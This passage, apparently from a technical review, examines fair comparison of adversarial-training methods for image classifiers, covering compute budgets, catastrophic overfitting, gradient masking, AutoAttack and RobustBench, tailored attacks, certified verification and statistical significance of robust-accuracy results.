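Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method in their benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with its two PGD-AT rows, where plain PGD-AT scores 44.33% and PGD-AT labelled as using weight averaging scores 50.49%. The memory figures suggest that plain PGD-AT was trained without averaging. It uses 0.08 to 0.09 GB less than plain FGSM on each dataset, as expected if it keeps no averaged copy of the weights, while PGD-AT with averaging uses exactly as much as FGSM.

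Averaging may not explain the whole 6.2-point gap, since it improved PGD-AT by only about one point in experiments by Gowal and colleagues. The plain row may also lack label smoothing, or averaging may matter more with this learning-rate schedule. Running PGD-AT with each technique alone would separate their effects.

The benchmark's main conclusion depends on which PGD-AT row is used as the reference. Of the 19 fast methods, 15 beat plain PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, but none beats PGD-AT with weight averaging. Since the fast methods appear to use averaging, the averaged row is the fair reference. Pan and Yao's statement that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT holds by a wide margin only against plain PGD-AT.

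Pan also helped to devise four of the methods compared (LIET, FGSM-UAP and two variants of FGSM-UAP) and CR, one of the attacks in the evaluation. The four methods are among the six most robust fast methods on CIFAR-10, and LIET is the most robust fast method on the other two datasets. The public code and shared settings limit how much this overlap could distort the results, but a benchmark's designers choose the recipe and know best how to implement their own methods.

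Teymourian and colleagues tested several of the same older methods with a different recipe, so their results provide a partial check on the benchmark. On ResNet-18, N-FGSM trails ten-step PGD-AT by 2.5 points in their results and by 2.7 in the benchmark (using the averaged row). But NuAT averages only 18.60% in their experiments, with a standard deviation of 19 points. They did not test LIET or FGSM-UAP, so the scores of Pan's methods still need an independent check.

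### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training saves compute only if it avoids catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks collapses, often within one epoch. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the training attack. The network can lower its training loss by becoming accurate on images perturbed by a full-size step but not on those perturbed by smaller steps. They took a network trained with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it against one-step attacks of other sizes. It classified 38.17% of images correctly at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. A normally robust network scores roughly 84% on unaltered images, and its accuracy falls steadily as the attack grows. This network's accuracy rose above that level at 5/255 before falling. Under PGD, it scored below 0.2% at all three sizes.

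Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, w̄, and tested networks on the straight line between this average and the current weights *w*:

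$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

After the collapse, moving from α = 0 to α = 1 changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Lowering the training loss would therefore do little to restore robustness. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout, because an average over many batches changes slowly even when the current weights drift suddenly.

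This finding weakens Pan and Yao's argument that weight averaging gives no method an advantage because they apply it to every method. Averaging can protect single-step methods from a collapse that is rare in PGD-AT. In 11 of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs, the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and did not collapse in the other seven. This protection probably explains why plain FGSM scores 37.28% in the benchmark but 0.00% on the same architecture in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments.

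Whether a method collapses also depends on the backbone. The table shows Teymourian and colleagues' mean AutoAttack scores over three seeds on CIFAR-10.

| Backbone | FGSM with random start | ZeroGrad | N-FGSM | PGD-AT, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 42.48% | 43.05% | 43.95% | 46.15% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15% | 42.61% | 43.96% | 46.46% |
| SENet-18 | 27.49% | 14.32% | 43.93% | 46.42% |
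| WideResNet-28 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.26% | 47.17% |

The low averages combine runs that worked with runs that failed completely. For FGSM with a random start on ResNet-18, the standard deviation is 20.01 points, consistent with one run at about 42% and two at zero. The SENet-18 figures fit two successes and one failure.

The training budget should include failed runs. If a share *p* of runs succeeds, a researcher needs 1/*p* runs on average to get one usable network, so single-step training takes 2/*p* forward and backward passes per batch rather than 2. If one run in three succeeds, it takes 6. Below a success rate of 2/11, about 18%, ten-step PGD-AT needs fewer passes.

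To prevent these failures, Pan resets the current weights to the averaged weights whenever validation robustness drops by more than a set amount, then continues training. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none with it. With the reset, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above every fast method in the benchmark.

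Pan took the competing scores from the benchmark's released results and did not retrain those methods. The new method's settings vary by dataset. On CIFAR-100, it takes about half as long to train as PGD-AT, while LIET takes a third as long. It beats LIET there by 0.51 points with the same number of epochs but about 50% more training time. The reset also fails for plain FGSM, because the averaged weights eventually follow the drift.

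Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. Here the trigger is the pattern left by the training attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. Both accounts can be compatible with Pan's, because they describe what the network has learned, while Pan's describes how its weights moved.

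When comparing methods, an early warning of failure matters more than knowing its cause. Teymourian and colleagues compare the direction of the input gradient before and after the attack step. In one FGSM run, the two directions began to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under FGSM. This check adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients, whereas monitoring with PGD requires many extra passes.

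### How robustness grows with compute

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to measure how much robustness extra compute buys. They varied the size of a WideResNet, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million generated images. They divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the highest AutoAttack score in each and fitted the curve

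$$\text{accuracy}=C\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha}$$

The fitted exponent α is only 0.01, so multiplying compute by 100 multiplies accuracy by 100<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 1.05. That would raise a score of 60% to just under 63%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

The curve describes this set of training recipes and may understate what other recipes could achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a WideResNet-70-16 for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%, but reached only 59.92% despite carefully checking their code and settings. This 3.7-point shortfall is larger than the gain their curve predicts from 100 times as much compute. They also trained each configuration only once and used at most a million generated images.

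Bartoldson and colleagues increased the network size and the amount of data together. They trained eight WideResNets, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the test loss as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited in size. *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the generated images.

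Training compute is approximately 7,822*ND* FLOPs. The constant is the product of two numbers: a TRADES update takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes, and each forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions in the image. Debenedetti and colleagues' figures for WideResNet-70-16 give almost the same number of operations per parameter, 292.

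For a fixed product *ND*, the loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. At that point, a small percentage increase in either network size or data would reduce the loss by the same amount. The best network size then grows as FLOPs<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and the best dataset size as FLOPs<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>. With good generated images, both exponents were near one half, so the best use of four times the compute is to roughly double both the network size and the amount of data.

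By this rule, the 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained to 70.69% robust accuracy in 2023 was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same number of training FLOPs on a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters and reached 71.59%. This also beat the 71.07% another team had reached by modifying the WideResNet design. A network less than a third as large can train on more than three times as many images for the same compute, and it needs less than a third of the compute for each prediction after training.

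The two networks trained with equal FLOPs but on different data. The smaller one saw more images, and a lower proportion of them were original photographs. It probably also saw images from newer generators, since each generator had supplied only 100 million. Part of the 0.9-point gain may therefore come from the images rather than from the better balance between network size and data. Both networks used TRADES, so a leaderboard score can change this much at equal compute without any change in training method.

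With a larger budget of more than 10²¹ FLOPs, a WideResNet-94-16 reached 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off near 90% however much compute researchers add, and that current methods would need about 10³⁰ FLOPs to get there. Part of this ceiling comes from the test itself, since three members of the team also misread many of the altered images that had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%.

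The 73.71% record has since been beaten, but the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 analysis has the same architecture with MeanSparse added. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that scaling the network and the synthetic data together can still bring large gains on ImageNet, so the flat curve from CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger datasets.

### Comparing methods over a range of budgets

Comparing methods at a single training budget can favour whichever method suits that length of training, just as comparing them at a single clean-accuracy target can favour one end of a trade-off curve. Measuring accuracy at several budgets avoids favouring one length of training.

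1. Choose the unit in advance: passes if all methods share a backbone, FLOPs if they do not. Report time and memory on named hardware as well.
2. Set at least three budgets, for example a quarter, a half and all of the cost of a standard PGD-AT run.
3. For a budget *B* and a method that costs *c* per epoch, train for *B*/*c* epochs. At 1,100 forward and backward passes per image, ten-step PGD-AT gets 100 epochs and a single-step method 550.
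4. Start a new run for each budget and fit the whole learning-rate schedule into it. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not yet had the low learning rates that usually raise accuracy, so it underestimates what a short run can achieve.
5. Choose checkpoints on validation images, plot accuracy against budget for each method, and report where the curves cross.

The baselines should include attacks with two or three steps, because many papers compare single-step methods only with the most compute-intensive version of PGD-AT. Two-step PGD-AT needs three forward and backward passes per batch, 50% more than a single-step method. On PathMNIST with PreActResNet-18, Teymourian and colleagues measured 40.84% for two-step PGD-AT and 35.54% for SORA, the best single-step method. On CIFAR-10, SORA scored higher, with 43.83% against 42.30%. Someone with a moderate compute budget and an unfamiliar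 dataset might therefore do better with a slightly stronger attack than with a more elaborate single-step method.

Researchers can also set a target accuracy and compare the compute needed to reach it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for language classifiers. It counts all the compute spent on defence, including the search for adversarial examples, until the attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. The success rate must still be low at the next checkpoint, and accuracy on normal inputs must stay within two points of its starting value. These conditions exclude lucky checkpoints and networks that have become useless. The weakness of this measure is that some methods never reach the target. Training with random tokens, for example, did not reach it at any model size.

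Whether to include tuning depends on who will use the result. Someone who reuses published settings pays for one run, while someone starting on a new dataset also pays for the search. With *n* tuning trials and generated images that *r* runs share, the total cost is

$$C_{\text{total}}=(n+1)\,C_{\text{run}}+\frac{C_{\text{data}}}{r}$$

If two methods need the same number of tuning trials, tuning doesn't change the ratio of their training times. The ratio does change if one method needs more trials than the other. For example, three LIET runs take 7,816 seconds at the benchmark's speed, which is longer than one run of PGD-AT with weight averaging. Papers should therefore report the time for a single run separately from the time spent on tuning.

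Debenedetti and colleagues leave data generation out of their FLOP counts because researchers can use existing generators and share the images between runs, and because they consider the compute negligible next to training. This is reasonable for a million images that each appear many times during training, but harder to justify for hundreds of millions that the network sees only once or twice. Suppose a generator makes 20 passes through a network that needs about as much compute per pass as the classifier. Each new image then takes about 20*F* to generate and 27*F* to train on, so generation adds roughly three-quarters to the training compute if only one run uses the images. Generation does not affect which method wins at a given training budget if every method uses the same images, but if only one method needs them, the compute belongs in that method's budget.

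## Testing every model with an attack that is strong enough

Even when methods have equal training budgets, the test at the end can favour one of them. The same attack may come close to the worst case against one network and fall far short of it against another. Let *r* be a network's true robust accuracy and *g* the overestimate, meaning the share of images that survive the attack but would not survive the best possible one. The measured lead of method B over method A is then

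$$(r_B+g_B)-(r_A+g_A)=(r_B-r_A)+(g_B-g_A)$$

The same attack can overestimate the robustness of two networks by different amounts. A method can therefore rank higher because it is more robust or because that particular attack is less effective against it, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

Four rows from Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results show how large the difference can be. SSAT is a single-step method, and N-AAER is a variant of AAER.

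| Method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| N-AAER | 52.84% | 52.37% | 47.38% |
| PGD-AT | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% |

SSAT and N-AAER are less than half a point apart under the 10-step attack but nine points apart under AutoAttack. SSAT leads plain PGD-AT by four points under the 10-step attack but trails it by six under AutoAttack. A longer PGD attack would not have exposed the problem, because going from 10 to 50 steps lowers SSAT's score by only 0.9 points.

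### Gradient masking

The usual reason for a large overestimate is gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when they give an attacker little useful direction, even though alterations that fool the network exist within the limit. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three forms in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Gradients can be missing or wrong because an operation has no usable derivative, vary randomly from one run to the next, or vanish or explode in a very deep computation. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects.

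A network can mask its gradients simply by being overconfident. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If *z*ᵢ is the network's score for class *i* and *p*ᵢ the probability it computes from the scores, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When *p*<sub>*y*</sub>, the probability of the correct class, is close to 1, every term is close to zero. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 in score. Then 1 − *p*<sub>*y*</sub> is about 0.12, and the attack has a clear direction. If we multiply all the scores by 100, the lead becomes 200 and 1 − *p*<sub>*y*</sub> falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack cannot move. The network still makes the same decision on every image, so its true robustness has not changed.

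In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that nearly all the gradient entries were zero in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD was ineffective against the network until Croce and Hein divided its scores by a constant.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid such failures without the user having to adjust anything. It runs several attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed to fool the model.

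1. **APGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps.** APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed points in the run, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.
2. **APGD with the DLR loss, 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.** The DLR loss, explained below, does not depend on the scale of the scores.
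3. **FAB, 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.** This attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, instead of the highest loss within the limit.
4. **Square Attack, 5,000 queries.** This attack tries random changes and looks only at the network's output scores, so masked gradients cannot mislead it.

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

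where *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss stays the same. The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD attack with the cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD with the same loss left 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

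The table shows why AutoAttack needs several parts. It gives Croce and Hein's results for four published CIFAR-10 networks, one each from Rice et al., Atzmon et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the Rice and Chan networks and 0.031 for the other two.

| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
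| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On Rice's network, which uses PGD-AT, APGD with the DLR loss would have been enough. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. FAB fools Xiao's network on none of the images it normally classifies correctly, and Square Attack leaves Chan's network with 71.43% accuracy, although that network's robustness is almost zero.

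AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. For Xiao's network, this gives a lower figure than any single attack, because different attacks fool the network on different images. Averaging the results of the four attacks would give 43.0%, more than twice the AutoAttack figure. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the criticisms of DeepSec, an earlier benchmark.

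Fixed settings also remove a choice that can bias a comparison. Someone who runs PGD has to pick a step size, a loss and a number of restarts, and a poor choice weakens the attack and raises the score of the method under test. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust between datasets or networks. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

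A handwritten-digit classifier trained for certification had a robust accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. A verifier proved that the true value was at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated this classifier's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as a final one.

### Masking that depends on settings and seeds

Gradient masking can also appear by chance in a standard baseline. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the seed. One typical run reached 24.41% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another reached 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Selecting by PGD accuracy would favor the second run, even though its AutoAttack accuracy is about half that of the first.

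In this study, a run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 30 runs at β = 1 were unstable. At β = 3, 10 out of 10 runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, 7 out of 10 with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. At β = 6, only one run in 30 was unstable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented instability at β = 3 but not at β = 1. At β = 1 with batches of 256, all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable, compared with one CIFAR-10 run in six.

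Those runs kept the learning rate constant, which few researchers do in practice. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 and ran each β three times.

| β | Unstable runs | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 0 of 3 | 29.40% | 24.40% |

The three values of β look almost equally good under PGD, but β = 1 is nearly useless under AutoAttack. Tuning TRADES by PGD accuracy could therefore select a setting that masks gradients, and TRADES would then look far weaker in the final AutoAttack test than it is at β = 6. The usual value of 6 is fairly safe on these datasets.

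Li and colleagues detected the masking during training with a measure of whether the attack has finished its work. For an attack that starts at image *x*⁰ and ends at *x*ᵏ, with *L* now the loss at the given image, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x^k)\rVert_1-\big\langle x^k-x^0,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

The first term estimates how much the best permitted change could raise the loss if the loss were linear, and the second estimates how much the attack's own change raises it. The value is near zero when the slope at the final image offers no further gain, and large when the attack could still have improved. In an unstable run, this value jumped in the epoch when masking began, although accuracy under PGD barely changed. When Li and colleagues responded to each jump by adding random noise to the next ten batches, the average AutoAttack score of previously unstable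 runs rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as for normal runs.

### What RobustBench controls

RobustBench ranks submitted networks by how well they withstand AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues accept only networks that meet three conditions, each of which rules out a design that makes standard attacks unreliable.

- The network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. Rounding each colour value to a few levels, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.
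- It must give the same output every time for the same image. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also blurs the definition of robust accuracy. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step to attack such networks, which lowered one defence from a published 52.8% to 26.3%, but Croce and colleagues warn that averaging may not be enough.
- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image, because computing gradients through the solution is difficult or very expensive.

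These rules exclude some defences that may work, including randomised ones with certificates. Croce and colleagues accept this because they consider a reliable score more important than an open competition.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should rarely find much that the other attacks missed, so such a drop suggests gradient masking. Results on a network from Xiao and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, prompted the rule. Running Square Attack on this network with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced its robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

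RobustBench standardises the test but not the training. Entries can differ in backbone, training data, recipe, compute and added components, and RobustBench records only some of these differences in notes. The perturbation limit also varies slightly, since three CIFAR-100 entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255.

### Why some networks need a tailored attack

An adaptive attack is one that researchers design for a particular defence after studying how it works. MeanSparse, the operator added to two leading RobustBench entries, shows why such attacks remain necessary. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert it before every activation function of a network that has already had robust training. For a feature *a* with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, it computes

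$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The operator removes small variations around the mean, which is meant to block weak features that an attacker could exploit. But its output is constant in this band around the mean, so the gradient there is zero and gives an attacker no information about that feature. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients. But they report that robustness was also higher under gradient-free attacks, and that their own adaptive attack lowered the scores only slightly.

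A later evaluation on RobustBench used a stronger adaptive attack that combined both versions of APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation. This technique uses the real operator to compute the network's output, but a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The gradient is then slightly wrong but no longer zero.

| Dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored attack |
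|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The apparent gains of 1.6 and 2.1 points became deficits of 0.6 and 0.4. All these figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that MeanSparse makes a network weaker, but there is no longer evidence that it makes one stronger. RobustBench now ranks the original network, which MeanSparse had seemed to beat, first on CIFAR-10 with 73.71%.

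Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, report a larger failure. They tested DUCAT, which gives a network a second, "dummy" output for each class, much as DBAT does, and trains it to assign attacked images to the dummy. At test time, a dummy output counts as the real class it belongs to. With *K* classes, an attack on an image of class *y* therefore succeeds only if

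$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i$$

Standard attacks try to push the score of class *y* below any other score. The easiest one to raise is the dummy *y* + *K*, and the network then still gives the correct answer. DAWA instead lowers both scores at once. It gives the class score the weight α and the dummy score the weight 1 − α, where

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

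so that most of the effort goes to whichever score is higher. Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT in combination with three training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| DUCAT combined with | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 62.71% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Consistency-AT | 63.80% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| MART | 57.81% | 50.18% | 39.83% |

The tailored attack exactly reverses AutoAttack's ranking. It also puts DUCAT with PGD-AT far below the 44% to 50% that PGD-AT alone reaches on ResNet-18 in other studies, though with different recipes. DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than all of AutoAttack did, so AutoAttack's failure was not due to too little computation. DUCAT also appears to meet RobustBench's three conditions, as it has ordinary gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop.

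Researchers often test new methods with weaker attacks than they have used on old baselines. Croce and colleagues note that new attacks have been tested so often on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues that some may have become specialised for them. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the results of the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points. A new method has had no such scrutiny, and its developers have little incentive to look for a stronger attack once theirs has failed. Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences that had already passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

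### Comparing attacks under equal budgets

Attacks also need fair comparisons, because an attack's name does not fully determine its strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., AAAI 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its software wraps the network, counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the best altered image found so far. Limiting steps would be less fair, because some attacks use several passes per step or restart many times.

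They score attacks on the size of the changes they need. For each image, the reference is the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. Plotting robust accuracy against the permitted size of change gives a curve for each attack, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. The optimality of an attack is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the size at which the reference curve reaches zero, *A* is the area under the attack's curve and *A*\* is the area under the reference curve. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. For example, if ρ is 0.95 and ε₀ is 2.5, the full rectangle has an area of 2.375. An attack with an area of 1.2, against 1.0 for the reference, scores 1.175/1.375, or 85%. Cinà and colleagues average these scores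 over several networks, so that an attack cannot rank highly by suiting just one.

Different implementations of APGD, the core of AutoAttack, received very different scores.

| Dataset and type of limit | Higher-scoring implementation | Lower-scoring implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART library) |
| CIFAR-10, sum of absolute changes | 90.9% (original code) | 25.6% (ART library) |
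| ImageNet, each colour value | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

Cinà and colleagues trace the gap between ART and the original code to the default number of random starting points. ART starts the attack from five points and the original code from one, so ART uses up its passes sooner. On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. These gaps are probably larger than in an ordinary robustness test, because AttackBench repeatedly runs APGD at different limits to find the smallest successful change, which makes restarts especially wasteful. Still, two papers reporting "accuracy under APGD" may have used attacks of quite different strength. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several attacks.

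### A protocol for matched attacks

1. Fix the threat model exactly, with the limit at 8/255 and not at the rounded 0.031, and apply it to the original image before any rescaling.
2. Attack the same test images for every method, and publish the list if it is only part of the test set.
3. Use one implementation and version of each attack, and report its loss, steps and restarts. Do not copy a baseline's score from a paper that used other code.
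4. Count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Which attack is stronger varies between networks. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-100 results, their additional CR attack lowers plain PGD-AT to 20.81%, compared with 21.44% under AutoAttack. For NuAT, AutoAttack is stronger, with 14.41% against 17.66%.
5. Design a tailored attack for each method, including the baselines, and set the same limits on computation and on working time for each. Run every tailored attack on all the networks it can handle. If possible, have someone other than the method's developers design its attack.
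6. Run sanity checks on each network, and publish the trained weights so that others can try stronger attacks.

Equal effort in step 5 is hard to define. A day's work attacking a baseline such as PGD-AT may barely lower its score, because it has no unusual component to exploit, while the same work on DUCAT halves its score. That difference is a real finding about the two methods, as long as the evaluator tried equally hard to break both. Making this effort only against competing methods creates the opposite bias.

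Most sanity checks for step 6 look for results that would be impossible or very unlikely if the attack were working well. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should fool the network on every image. A larger limit should not raise robust accuracy, a multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. Adding steps and restarts should eventually stop lowering robust accuracy. The FOSC measure also shows whether individual attacks have converged.

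Failing one of these checks strongly suggests a problem, but passing them all is only weak evidence of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise the common practice of treating five such signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and argue that the five signs miss some cases of masked gradients. SSAT's accuracy falls slightly and then levels off as PGD gets more steps, which is normal, yet it drops another 13 points under AutoAttack.

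### Matching the verifier and its time limit

Certified accuracy has the reverse problem, because a weak verifier makes a network look less robust than it is. Using the same verifier on two networks can still favour one of them, if the verifier fails to certify a larger share of the other's robust images.

Complete verifiers, which would settle every image given unlimited time, show how this happens. Such a verifier first computes an interval for the input of each ReLU. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the ReLU is linear over it and causes no difficulty. If the interval includes zero, the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases. With *k* such units, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. A verifier that checks 1,000 cases per second can check a million in 1,000 seconds, enough for about 20 such units in the worst case. In 100 seconds, it can handle about 17.

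Networks trained with interval bounds tend to have few units that the verifier must split, so a short time limit lowers their verified accuracy only a little. Networks trained mainly on attacked images have many more such units, and a short limit can leave most of their images undecided. A table that combines an older method's score from a simple verifier with a newer method's score from a complete one gives the newer method an advantage unrelated to training.

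A fair comparison uses the same verifier, version and settings for every network, with the same time limit per image on the same hardware. A faster GPU does more work in the same number of seconds, so old results may need to be rerun even if the time limit has not changed. If a study covers only part of the test set, it should use the same images for every method.

Papers should also divide the test images into those the verifier proves safe, those the network misclassifies (with or without an alteration), and those still undecided when time runs out. The share of images in the first group is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the combined share of the first and third groups is an upper bound. Method B is certainly more robust than method A on that test set if B's lower bound exceeds A's upper bound. By this rule, CTBENCH's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 do not settle whether MTL-IBP (lower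 bound 35.41%) is more robust than PGD-AT (upper bound 35.93%).

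## Random variation, significance and what to report

Even a perfect attack would measure robust accuracy only for one trained network on one set of test images. The score would change with a different sample of images or a different training seed. These two kinds of variation need separate calculations, but most results tables give only the spread over a few seeds.

### Variation from the test images

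If a network classifies a share *p* of *n* independently drawn test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the binomial standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) checked the binomial formula on three classification tasks by repeatedly resampling the data, and it matched the observed spread.

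If two networks scoring about 50% were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 points. Researchers normally test both on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels in the difference.

McNemar's test therefore uses only the images that separate the networks. Let *b* be the number that only the first network classifies correctly under attack, and *c* the number that only the second does. If the two are equally robust, *b* and *c* should differ only by chance:

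$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}\qquad\qquad z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If exactly one of the two networks is right on 800 of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 points, well under half the unpaired figure. Two networks can therefore differ significantly even if their separate confidence intervals overlap. *Paired bootstrapping* also accounts for the pairing, by resampling the test items many times and recomputing both scores on each resample. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) uses it to compare language systems, and presents the top of its leaderboard as a band of indistinguishable systems rather than a strict order.

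### Variation from the seed

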